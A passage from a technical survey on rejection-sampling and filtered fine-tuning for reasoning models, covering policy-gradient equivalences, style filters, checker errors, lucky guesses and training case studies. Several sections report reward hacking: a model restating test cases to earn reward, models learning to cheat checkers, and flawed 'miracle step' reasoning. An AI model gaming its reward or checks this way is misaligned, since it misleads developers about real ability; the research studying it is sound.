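A correctness filter keeps the 15% of traces that are correct and readable and the 45% that are correct and unreadable. The readable share therefore drops from 40% to 25% (15 out of 60). This is consistent with the result above, because the filter leaves the ratio of readable to unreadable among correct traces at 1 to 3. The share drops because most of the readable traces are wrong, and the filter removes them. A developer who relied on imitating correct solutions alone to restore readable reasoning would make it less common.

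Next, the developer could add a style filter that passes 95% of readable traces and 10% of unreadable ones. Readable traces that survive both filters make up 14.25% of the original samples and unreadable ones 4.5%, so the readable share rises to 76%. Fewer than 19% of samples survive, compared with 60% under the correctness filter alone, so the developer has to draw about three times as many samples for a training set of the same size.

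### Imitating successes as a policy gradient

Filtering and imitating is a rough policy-gradient step, and a short derivation shows how rough. Write p(x) for the probability that the model answers prompt x correctly. With a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the policy gradient is the gradient of p(x). Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

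$$\nabla p(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = p(x)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y\ \text{correct}\big]$$

The expectation on the right is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on correct samples. So on any one prompt, the two methods push the weights in the same direction and differ only by the factor p(x). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes this equivalently in terms of objectives. The plain policy gradient maximizes the average of p(x), and rejection sampling maximizes the average of log p(x). An idealized version of GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of the arcsine of the square root of p(x).

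These differences decide how much effort goes to hard prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weight that each method puts on the gradient of p(x), from which the following values come:

| Success rate on the prompt | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Fine-tuning on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.05 |

The last column applies when every prompt contributes equally to the training set, for example because the developer keeps the same number of correct traces for each. A developer who keeps every correct trace will have 19 times as many from the 95% prompt as from the 5% prompt. This cancels the extra weight on hard prompts and leaves the plain policy gradient.

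Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the equivalence holds only for the first step after sampling. Once the weights have moved, the saved traces no longer come from the current model, and further steps pull it toward the fixed target q instead of up the current gradient. This is convenient for a supervised round, because traces that would be stale for a policy gradient are still the right data for fitting q, and generating and checking traces often takes far more compute than training on them again.

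All three objectives depend only on p(x), the total probability of a correct answer, and not on how the model divides that probability among correct traces. Davis and Recht note that a flexible enough model reaches the optimum of any of these objectives by always answering correctly. Such a model could write clean prose or fragments in three languages and be optimal either way. The style it ends up with must therefore depend on where training started and how it proceeded.

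### Expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues reached the same filtered target from a different direction. Their method, ReST-EM, takes its name from expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the trace, and the "observation" is success, written O = 1. For any distribution q over traces,

$$\log P(O = 1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(O = 1 \mid x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

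The procedure raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps.

The expectation step holds the model fixed and finds the best q, which is proportional to π(y | x) times P(O = 1 | x, y). If success means passing both filters, the second factor is r(x, y) f(y), and the best q is the filtered target. In practice, sampling and filtering carry out this step.

The maximization step holds q fixed and adjusts the model. Only the KL term involves the model's weights, and reducing it is the same as raising the log-probability of the traces that passed the filter, which is supervised fine-tuning. Neither step can lower the bound, and the bound is exact after each expectation step, so a full cycle, carried out perfectly, cannot lower the probability of success.

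Singh and colleagues filtered only for correctness, so their guarantee covered the chance of a right answer. Adding a style filter changes the guarantee to cover the chance that a response passes both filters, so accuracy can fall.

### What the wrong answers add

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, with 0-or-1 rewards, GRPO amounts to weighted supervised learning on both correct and wrong responses. A filtered round differs mainly in leaving out the wrong ones. In one small step with unlimited samples, this omission doesn't change the direction of the update. Wrong responses get negative weight because a baseline is subtracted from the reward, and this subtraction makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction.

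The model loses variety over many training steps with few samples each. Raising the probability of one correct trace lowers the probability of everything else the model might have written, including correct traces that were not sampled, whereas penalizing a wrong trace leaves more probability for the alternatives. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters on each kind of update separately. Reinforcing only correct responses raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k, because the responses became less varied. Penalizing only wrong responses improved on the base model at every k up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO.

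*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of rejection sampling with GRPO. Its simplest method, RAFT, samples four responses per prompt, fine-tunes on the correct ones, and samples again from the updated model. RAFT++ adds the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO uses. Reinforce is the plain policy gradient, and Reinforce-Rej modifies it by removing prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. The scores are average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

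| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

The gap between RAFT++ and GRPO is 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other, which is small compared with the gain over the untrained models. RAFT++ learned faster for about the first 100 iterations. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, then settled at a low level. Its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues concluded that training on wrong answers helps mainly by keeping the model exploring.

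Wrong answers did not help, however, when all four responses to a prompt were wrong. Reinforce used rewards of +1 and −1, so these prompts lowered the probability of everything the model had tried without reinforcing anything better. Removing these prompts, which GRPO already ignores, gave the largest improvement in the LLaMA experiments. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little.

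Aiming at successes does not necessarily narrow a model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that aims at the same logarithmic objective as rejection sampling, but draws fresh samples throughout training and uses wrong answers to reduce noise. On two Qwen3 models, the method raised pass@k above both the base model and GRPO in seven of eight evaluation settings. Singh and colleagues also found that ReST-EM improved pass@k. The filtered target keeps correct traces in their original proportions to one another, so the narrowing in the other experiments probably comes more from how training approaches the target than from the target itself.

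Discarded traces also contain useful information. *NFT* (2025) starts from the fact that the old policy is a mixture of its correct and wrong traces, weighted by the success rate. In the worked example, 60% of traces are correct, and 25% of those are readable. The other 40% are wrong, and 62.5% of those are readable, which gives the original 40% readable share overall. Subtracting the wrong part from the whole leaves the correct part, and *NFT* uses this relationship to train on wrong answers toward the filtered target.

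Developers still have a good reason to leave wrong answers out of a supervised round. A trace's log-probability can fall without limit, so training that rewards lowering it can continue to do so until the model breaks. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the objective has an upper bound without negative examples, which makes training stable. This stability matters when a model trains on the same saved data two or three times, as DeepSeek's did.

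### When the style filter is gone

Suppose training now goes back to selecting for correctness alone. How long does the 76% last?

The calculation needs fresh prompts. A model that fitted the filtered target perfectly would never be wrong on the old ones, and a correctness filter would have nothing left to remove. Assume that the model takes its new mix of styles to the fresh prompts, and that readable traces still succeed 37.5% of the time and unreadable ones 75%. It is easiest to work with the odds, meaning the readable share divided by the unreadable share. One round changes them as follows, where s is a style's success rate and f its chance of passing the style filter:

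$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{s_{\text{readable}}}{s_{\text{unreadable}}} \times \frac{f_{\text{readable}}}{f_{\text{unreadable}}}$$

The success ratio is 0.5 and the style filter's ratio was 9.5, so the filtered round multiplied the odds by 0.5 × 9.5 = 4.75. Without the filter, each round halves the odds.

| After | Readable share | Accuracy on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 60% |
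| Round with correctness and style filters | 76% | 47% |
| Round with correctness filter only | 61% | 52% |
| Another | 44% | 58% |
| Another | 28% | 64% |

Three rounds of selection for correctness more than undo the gain. If both styles instead have the same success rate, such as 60%, the success ratio is 1 and a readable share of 76% stays at 76% however many rounds follow.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give the general rule for repeated rounds. When success rates are fixed, each option's share after k rounds is proportional to its starting share multiplied by the kth power of its success rate. The most successful option eventually takes over, and an option with no probability at the start never appears. If the readable style has disappeared completely, selection cannot bring it back, and the developer has to supply examples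 from elsewhere.

The mix changes very slowly when the options' success rates are close. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round moves an even split only to 49.5% and 50.5%. At that rate, halving the odds of choosing the less successful option takes about 35 rounds, compared with one in the example above.

Lasting re-anchoring therefore depends on both the style filter and the success gap. A round raises the readable share only if the style filter's bias toward readable traces outweighs the higher success rate of unreadable ones. Here, the filter must pass readable traces more than twice as often as unreadable ones. Passing them exactly twice as often in every round would hold the share steady. If the style filter is applied only once, the gain lasts only if readable reasoning succeeds about as often as unreadable reasoning.

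A reinforcement stage pushes toward the more successful style for the same reason that filtered rounds do. DeepSeek's test of the language reward fits this explanation, since language consistency declined without the reward. But a reinforcement stage is not a series of exact filtered rounds, so the table can't predict how many updates it would take to lose the gain.

The accuracy column shows why the pressure exists. The style-filtered round raised the chance of surviving both filters from 19% to 29% on fresh prompts, as expected from expectation-maximization, but accuracy fell by 13.5 points. Every later gain in accuracy comes from undoing this re-anchoring. Russo proves that exactly imitating true successes cannot lower the success rate. Imitating a proxy for success can lower it, and the effect depends on how sharply the proxy separates the options and how well its ranking of them agrees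 with real success. In this example the two disagree completely, because the filter favours the style that fails more often.

Filtering on form need not reduce accuracy. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) ran five rounds of expert iteration with a score that rewarded a trace for making the right answer more likely and penalized it for each token. Compared with STaR, which filters for correctness alone, this method used 23% fewer tokens on a 3-billion-parameter model and 32% fewer on an 8-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy was slightly higher on both, at 50.1% against 47.4% for the smaller model and 63.5% against 61.9% for the larger. On those tasks, shorter traces were apparently no less successful than longer ones. The experiment tested length rather than readability, but it shows that a filter applied in every round can change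 how a model writes without making it worse at the task.

Such a filter can also be used during reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only to answers that are correct and within a length limit. The resulting gradient has the same form as that of supervised fine-tuning on the traces that pass, except that the current model generates the traces.

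### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The calculation assumes that the model fits the filtered target perfectly, that there are only two styles, and that each style's success rate never changes. All three are false to some degree, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

A correct trace with a 1% chance of appearing will be missing from a set of 16 samples about 85% of the time, and even a model that fits those samples perfectly can't learn the missing trace from them. For a style that appears across thousands of prompts, these chance omissions mostly average out, but systematic biases do not. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds two such biases in reinforcement learning: correct traces that were already likely are more likely to be reinforced, and they also receive disproportionately large increases in probability. Supervised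 rounds can also narrow a model. In *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, rejection-sampling fine-tuning left the model imitating a few common templates, which hurt the reinforcement learning that followed. The remedy was a filter that kept varied solutions to the same task.

If training favours whatever is already common, the 1-to-3 ratio in the worked example would get worse under a correctness filter, because readable traces are a minority of the correct ones. After a style-filtered round, readable traces are the majority, and the same tendency would help keep them in the majority.

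A reasoning style may work well on some questions and badly on others. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an unfamiliar arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stood for numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting value, which is easiest to find by working backward. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture, then ran GRPO on longer problems. The single-strategy models levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The mixed model reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem because it learned which strategy suited each kind.

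Neither strategy replaced the other. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the share of forward traces ended up close to that percentage. Readable reasoning could similarly survive on questions where it works at least as well as unreadable reasoning and disappear from the rest, a difference that an average over all questions would hide.

*On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) offers some support for the assumption that the success rate of each reasoning pattern stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Chen, Li and Zou sorted a model's traces into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end, and compared how often each appeared before and after training with PPO. To measure how well each pattern worked, they gave the model the opening of a trace in that pattern and had it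 finish. Training shifted the model toward patterns with higher success rates, while the rates sometimes barely moved. The result was clearest on a puzzle in which the model adds and subtracts given numbers to reach a target.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a larger change. Backward reasoning became much more accurate on the problems it suited, provided that the reinforcement stage used harder problems than the fine-tuning had. After a style-filtered round, most of a model's practice is in the readable style. If that practice makes readable reasoning more accurate, the success gap will shrink and the readable share will fall more slowly than the table suggests, but if the unreadable style improves faster, the share will fall more quickly. Neither study sorted its traces by readability, so we can't tell from them which is more likely.

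## Collecting and filtering the model's own traces

To run a supervised round, a developer has to decide when to pause reinforcement learning, which questions to give the model, how many answers to sample, and which answers to keep. Several of these decisions change what kind of reasoning enters the training set, sometimes unintentionally, although most seem to be only about how much compute to use.

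### When to stop and what to ask

DeepSeek sampled traces after its first reinforcement learning stage had converged. Waiting reduces the number of samples needed per correct trace: a model that is right 20% of the time needs half as many as one that is right 10% of the time. But the longer training also gives the model more time to learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *AUXSPEC*, where they trained models to write formal specifications in the proof language Lean. A formal specification states exactly what a correct program must do. Their reward normally combines test cases with approval from language-model judges. When they removed the judges while training a 9-billion-parameter model, it learned to restate the test cases in its prompt instead of specifying the problem. By step 150, about 85% of its specifications earned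 the reward, but its success rate on held-out problems under the full criteria had fallen to 20.0% from a peak of 35.8% at step 100. A developer who watched only the reward would have sampled from the worse checkpoint, so the decision to stop should be based on a test outside the reward.

Collecting traces later in training does not reduce flawed reasoning either. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model through reinforcement learning and used a larger model to look for invalid steps in traces that reached the right answer. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of these traces with an invalid step stayed near 30%.

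The prompts can come from outside the reinforcement stage, as some of DeepSeek's did, but they need reliable reference answers. If a reference is wrong, the filter rejects every sound trace and keeps only those that reach the same wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks and wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Questions with several acceptable answers cause a similar problem, because the filter accepts only the one listed as the reference. Wang and colleagues left such questions out.

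### How many samples to draw

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that n samples include at least one correct answer is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For prompts that the model answers correctly 10% of the time, drawing 4 samples per prompt yields at least one correct answer for 34% of them, and drawing 16 yields one for 81%. The table below assumes equal numbers of prompts at four levels of accuracy. Its last three columns are for 16 samples per prompt.

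| Accuracy on the prompt | Solved with 4 samples | Solved with 16 samples | Correct traces per prompt | Share of data, keeping all | Share of data, keeping at most one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 0.16 | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 1.6 | 6.6% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 94% | >99.9% | 8 | 33.1% | 33.7% |
| 90% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 14.4 | 59.6% | 33.7% |

If the developer keeps every correct trace, the easiest prompts supply 60% of the data and the two hardest groups together supply 7%. Keeping at most one trace per prompt raises the share of the two hardest groups to about a third, but discards 88% of the correct traces. Wang and colleagues kept at most three traces per problem and task. That cap removed only 11 samples, because they ran one chain of attempts per problem and task in each round.

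The 34% and 81% figures apply only if the model has a 10% chance of solving every prompt. A model that always solves a tenth of the prompts and never solves the rest also has 10% accuracy, but drawing more samples would not increase the number of prompts it solves. Drawing a few samples for every prompt takes little compute and helps distinguish these cases. The rest of the sampling budget can then go to prompts with mixed results.

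Temperature affects the yield too. A low temperature concentrates the samples on the model's most likely replies, which helps when those replies are right. When they are wrong, extra samples mostly repeat the same mistake. A high temperature makes the text more varied but also more incoherent. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 to collect training data and 0.3 to evaluate their models.

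### Checking the answers

Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and language-model judges by accepting wrong ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

The judge's errors do more damage when the model is less accurate. With those error rates, about 4% of the accepted traces have wrong answers if the model is right 90% of the time, but 78% do if it is right only 10% of the time. A lenient judge therefore does the most harm on the hard prompts that a cap is meant to protect.

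Wrongly rejecting a correct answer does less obvious harm, since the developer can draw another sample, but it can unintentionally filter responses by style. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and the checker had usually rejected these because of their language, formatting or notation. During reinforcement learning, one model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

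Reusing the reinforcement stage's reward as the filter is also risky because the model may already have learned to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from traces of which only 1.2% cheated the checker. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that learned without such traces also cheated, so the traces did not clearly make cheating more common. However, real performance in those two models only stopped improving. Filtering the traces with a more trustworthy check removed the inherited cheating.

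### How lucky answers pass

Even a perfect answer checker accepts lucky guesses. Suppose a model solves 10% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It guesses correctly on a quarter of the remaining 90%, which is 22.5% of all questions. The checker therefore accepts 32.5% of the traces, and 69% of those are guesses.

| Questions truly solved | 4 options | 10 options | 1,000 possible answers |
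|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% | 1% | 0.01% |

Drawing more samples raises the share of lucky guesses in the data if the developer also caps the number of traces kept per question. With 16 samples, the model guesses right at least once on 99% of the questions it cannot solve. If the developer keeps one correct trace per question, guesses make up 90% of the data instead of 69%. The cap keeps easy questions from crowding out hard ones, but it also fills the data with lucky answers to questions that are too hard for the model.

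*Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, acknowledges this weakness. The model's reinforcement stage used only multiple-choice questions, so it could learn to answer correctly without mastering the clinical reasoning behind the answers.

A model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning as well as by blind guessing. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types. In the most common type, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In others, it generalized from a few cases, assumed something convenient that happened to be true, made errors that didn't affect the answer, or got the right number by coincidence, as in the baker's trace with cancelling errors. In the last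 type, the "miracle step", the correct expression simply appeared after a confused derivation.

Flaws like these are common in stronger models too. Ding and colleagues found them in 20% to 40% of the correct traces from three models, including one with 70 billion parameters. They were most common on questions the model rarely got right.

### Separating sound traces from lucky ones

**Harder answer formats.** Asking for a number instead of a letter almost eliminates blind guessing, as the table above shows, but it does not stop a model from recalling an answer. Mang and colleagues asked their model for answers without any working and collected its 64 most likely replies. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and for 83% of problems with miracle steps. Recall was at least as common on olympiad problems, whose answers can be formulas or functions.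 Mang and colleagues think memorization from pre-training is a likely cause.

**Agreement across samples.** A developer could accept a question only if all four samples give the right answer. Blind guessing passes this test on one in 256 four-option questions, so the share of guesses in the example falls from 69% to 3%. The test also removes difficult questions that the model can solve. A question it solves half the time has only a 6% chance of passing. A memorized answer will usually pass, since the model gives it every time. Agreement is also a poor substitute for an answer key. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

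**A critic model.** Another language model can read each trace and look for faults. Ding and colleagues found that many critics catch most flawed traces but also object to trivia such as unsimplified fractions. A supervised round can tolerate these false alarms better than reinforcement learning can, because the developer can replace a wrongly rejected trace and use a larger, slower critic. If a critic rejects 80% of the guesses and 20% of the sound traces, the share of guesses falls from 69% to 36%, which is much better but still high.

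Critics may also mistake good style for good logic. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a trace. When researchers rephrased the responses of a model trained against it, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. One defence is to require the critic to give evidence for its objections. In the pipeline that produced Wang and colleagues' first training data, a judge could reject a specification only by quoting a sentence from the problem and naming a wrong output that the specification would allow.

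**Process checks.** A program can recompute every equation in a trace, as Yuan and colleagues did, but there is nothing to recompute when the model skips the derivation. Mang and colleagues scored each trace against a rubric written for that problem. Using these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning reduced miracle steps by 71% and raised the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound solution among 1,024 samples from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, but it comes from a reward rather than a one-time filter, and every problem needs its own rubric.

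### A million traces from one round

Tencent's robot-control model, released in July 2026, closely followed DeepSeek's sequence. It works with images and text and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. According to *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent first fine-tuned a pre-trained checkpoint on general robotics data and a few tens of thousands of carefully checked reasoning traces, then strengthened the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning.

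Tencent did not train on the traces from the reinforcement stage itself, because it considered them a mixture of correct and spurious reasoning from a narrow distribution. It used the reinforced model to write 4 new traces for each query in a large pool that had only direct answers, and applied three filters:

1. **Correctness.** The answer had to reach a threshold on the same reward that the reinforcement stage used. For example, a box drawn around an object had to overlap sufficiently with the reference box.
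2. **Trace quality.** A language-model critic scored the trace for coherence, lack of repetition and whether its steps matched the image. Tencent rejected low-quality traces and shortcuts.
3. **Self-consistency.** Tencent favoured queries whose retained traces agreed on the final answer, to reduce the number of lucky guesses.

About 1 million traces remained. Tencent fine-tuned the original pre-trained checkpoint on these traces and the remaining direct-answer data. It ran this cycle only once because it found that one was enough. In the second reinforcement stage, it trained one copy of the model on tasks with graded rewards and another on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, then merged their weights.

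The same reinforced model produced both the new traces and the ones Tencent avoided, so any improvement in reasoning had to come from the new queries and the filters. The correctness filter cannot catch answers that exploit the reward, because it uses that same reward. If the self-consistency filter compares only correct traces, it adds little on questions with one exact answer, because those traces all agree. The critic therefore has to remove most of the spurious reasoning. With only 4 samples per query, the data probably overrepresent queries that the model already answered well.

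The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the best of the similarly sized models that Tencent tested. This compares complete models, so it doesn't measure how much the filters contributed.

### Repairing rejected answers

A developer can also ask the model to fix a failed answer instead of sampling a new one. Wang and colleagues did this with a 27-billion-parameter model in three rounds of expert iteration, restarting from the base model each round. All three rounds came before their reinforcement learning stage, so the model writing the traces had not yet trained on their reward.

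For each problem and task, the model wrote an answer and revised it until the answer was accepted or the model ran out of attempts. To be accepted, an answer had to compile, pass its tests and satisfy the judges. If a judge rejected it, the judge's reasons went into the prompt for the next attempt.

| Round | Maximum repair rounds | Chains of attempts | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Training samples added |
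|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems | 8 | 5,239 | 2,268 | 43% | 3,610 |
| Codeforces problems | 8 | 3,778 | 1,248 | 33% | 2,137 |
| Last round | 16 | 3,208 | 1,444 | 45% | 521 |

The last round added few samples because Wang and colleagues excluded its results on reinforcement-learning problems from the fine-tuning data. In the LeetCode round, only 685 of the 2,268 accepted chains passed on the first attempt, so the acceptance rate without repair would have been 13%.

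The judges' objections seem to account for much of the benefit. Wang and colleagues gave the finished model 16 attempts at each of 75 difficult contest problems. It produced an acceptable specification for 61% of the problems when the attempts were independent, and for 83% when it repaired its attempts using feedback from the compiler and judges. When it saw only compiler messages and stopped at the first version that compiled, it succeeded on 44%.

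Repairing an answer until the judges approve it also gives the model many chances to get a wrong answer accepted. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications from the finished models and found errors in 10, a rate that is tolerable for training data.

Repairing answers also changes what the model learns from the traces. Wang and colleagues turned some repaired answers into ordinary training examples by combining the first attempt, the feedback and the correction in one trace. A model that imitates such a trace learns to raise objections that originally came from a judge. That may be useful, but the trace is no longer a record of the model reaching an answer unaided.

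### Selecting traces or rewriting them

Rewriting traces can add a form of reasoning that the model never produces, which selection cannot do, but it weakens the link between the trace and the answer, as in DeepSeek's cold start. When Wang and colleagues shortened the long reasoning from their first data, they tried to limit this problem by accepting a rewritten trace only if the original supported every sentence and the answer did not appear before its derivation.

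*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares a simple form of each approach on Qwen3-8B, using 13,000 mathematics problems. For selection, the researchers drew 8 responses per problem and kept the shortest correct one. For rewriting, they cut the summary that normally follows the reasoning down to the final answer. They also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for text written after the trace first reaches the correct answer. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

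| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 8,295 |
| Shortest correct response | 69.7% | 7,536 |
| Summary removed | 70.1% | 7,475 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.8% | 6,303 |
| Shortest correct response, then reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 6,344 |
| Summary removed, then reinforcement learning | 68.7% | 5,918 |

Selecting short responses and rewriting responses to remove the summary each reduced length by about 10%, with almost no change in accuracy. After reinforcement learning, selection no longer affected length, but removing the summary still shortened responses by about 6%. The rewriting left the reasoning itself unchanged, so the result provides little evidence about more ambitious rewrites like DeepSeek's.

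Choosing the shortest correct trace is also risky when guesses can be marked correct. A guess needs no derivation, so it may well be the shortest correct trace.

Ranking traces and keeping the best can work much better than keeping any that meet a minimum, whatever quality a developer selects for. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a customer's next purchase. A larger model wrote five traces for each purchase history, and the researchers scored each trace by how much it raised the probability of the correct item. Since 94% of the traces raised it at least slightly, keeping the first one that did so was little better than choosing at random. After reinforcement learning, the two methods scored 0.0594 and 0.0587 on a measure of how highly the model ranked the correct item, while keeping the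 best of the five scored 0.0746. But the traces were scored only by their effect on the answer, so a trace that just named the correct item could score very well.

### Which choices favour a form of reasoning

The number of samples and the cap on kept traces affect the balance between easy and hard questions, but neither selects traces by how they are written. The tests used to filter traces vary more than these two settings.

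| Test | What it directly checks | Preference about form |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, agreement, probability of the correct answer | Answer | None intended, though a checker may favour certain notation or languages |
| Recomputed equations, problem-specific rubrics | Steps | Steps must be explicit enough to check |
| Critic model | Steps and style | The critic's, guided by the developer's instructions |
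| Shortest correct trace | Answer and length | The developer's preference for brevity |
| Language, paragraph and repetition rules | Style | The developer's idea of readable or stable text |
| Rewriting | Usually style | That of the person or model doing the rewriting |

Some rules about style serve the training process more than the reader. In *HaPRL* (2026), which describes a model that searches images, a filter removed 700 of 6,757 cold-start traces because phrases about recovering from mistakes, or long repeated sentences, dominated them. Fine-tuning on such traces causes the model to loop endlessly when it runs.

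Filtering with a learned scorer can move the data away from human examples. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loop in which the reinforced model answers the prompts in its own cold-start dataset. If a reward model scores the new response above the existing one, the new response replaces it, and the next cold-start model trains on the updated dataset. Any human-written or human-edited examples in the dataset are also replaced when they score lower than the model's responses.

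## Choosing which checkpoint to retrain and what data to mix in

After filtering the traces, a developer can retrain an earlier checkpoint on them, continue training the reinforced one, or train a fresh copy of the model on the output of several reinforced specialists.

| Option | What the new model keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from an earlier checkpoint | The earlier checkpoint's abilities and whatever the traces teach | Any other effect of reinforcement | Enough traces to teach the reasoning again, plus data for other skills |
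| Continue from the reinforced checkpoint | Nearly everything, including faults | Whatever the new data displace | Low, since the model already has the skills |
| Combine several specialists | Most of each specialist's skill in its own field | Skills that no specialist's data cover | One reinforcement run per specialist, then the merger |

DeepSeek restarted for R1, and so did Tencent for its robot-control model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an olympiad mathematics system whose developers instead continued training a finished model, Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra. They fine-tuned one copy on a corpus about proofs and trained another with reinforcement learning. They then ran both alongside the original, so they never had to merge the models.

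### What a restart discards

Outcome reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer ways of answering. An earlier checkpoint doesn't have that narrowness in its weights. When it is retrained on text traces kept from the reinforced model, it can inherit only changes that affect those traces, even if the effect is only statistical.

The clearest evidence for this comes from failed training runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes how small numerical mismatches between the software that generated text and the software that trained on it sometimes built up until a run collapsed. Resuming from a checkpoint before the collapse often failed, because the damage had entered the weights many steps before it became visible. Fine-tuning an earlier model on the run's traces preserved the progress without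 carrying over the damage.

Restarting may not remove the reinforced model's habits, because the traces come from that model and may carry them. Suppose the reinforced model cheats on 5% of coding tasks and a filter catches four in five of the cheats. About 1% of the remaining traces still cheat. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model somewhere between its starting point and the data, so a restarted model that began with no cheating would end up between 0% and 1%, and a continued one between 1% and 5%. Restarting helps, but only the filter lowers the cheating rate in the data both models learn from.

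The starting checkpoint matters more on prompts unlike any in the data, because there the retrained model mostly behaves like the checkpoint it started from, whether that was the reinforced model or its ancestor. This may be why restarting from the ancestor helped Singh and colleagues mainly on tasks outside the training data. But their checkpoints had been through supervised rounds only, so the result may not hold for a model that has been through a long reinforcement stage.

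Restarting does not restore variety that the traces lack. Microsoft AI restarted one model using traces from only the final reinforced checkpoint and another using traces from several late checkpoints. The first did worse once reinforcement learning resumed. Microsoft AI suggests that the mixed traces were more varied and left more room for exploration. If restarting restored variety by itself, the choice of traces should have mattered less.

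### How Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI pre-trained it on 30 trillion tokens. It used no text generated by language models and tried to remove such text from the data it collected. *Mid-training*, a later phase of the same kind of training, added more science, mathematics and code. The model had seen no reasoning traces when reinforcement learning began, and Microsoft AI started it off with the prompt template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero.

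The reinforcement algorithm was a modified GRPO. One change widened the upper clipping limit when the model's output became too uniform and narrowed it when the output became too random. Another capped extreme probability ratios that ordinary clipping ignores. The reward had three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{lang}} R_{\text{lang}} - w_{\text{len}} R_{\text{len}}$$

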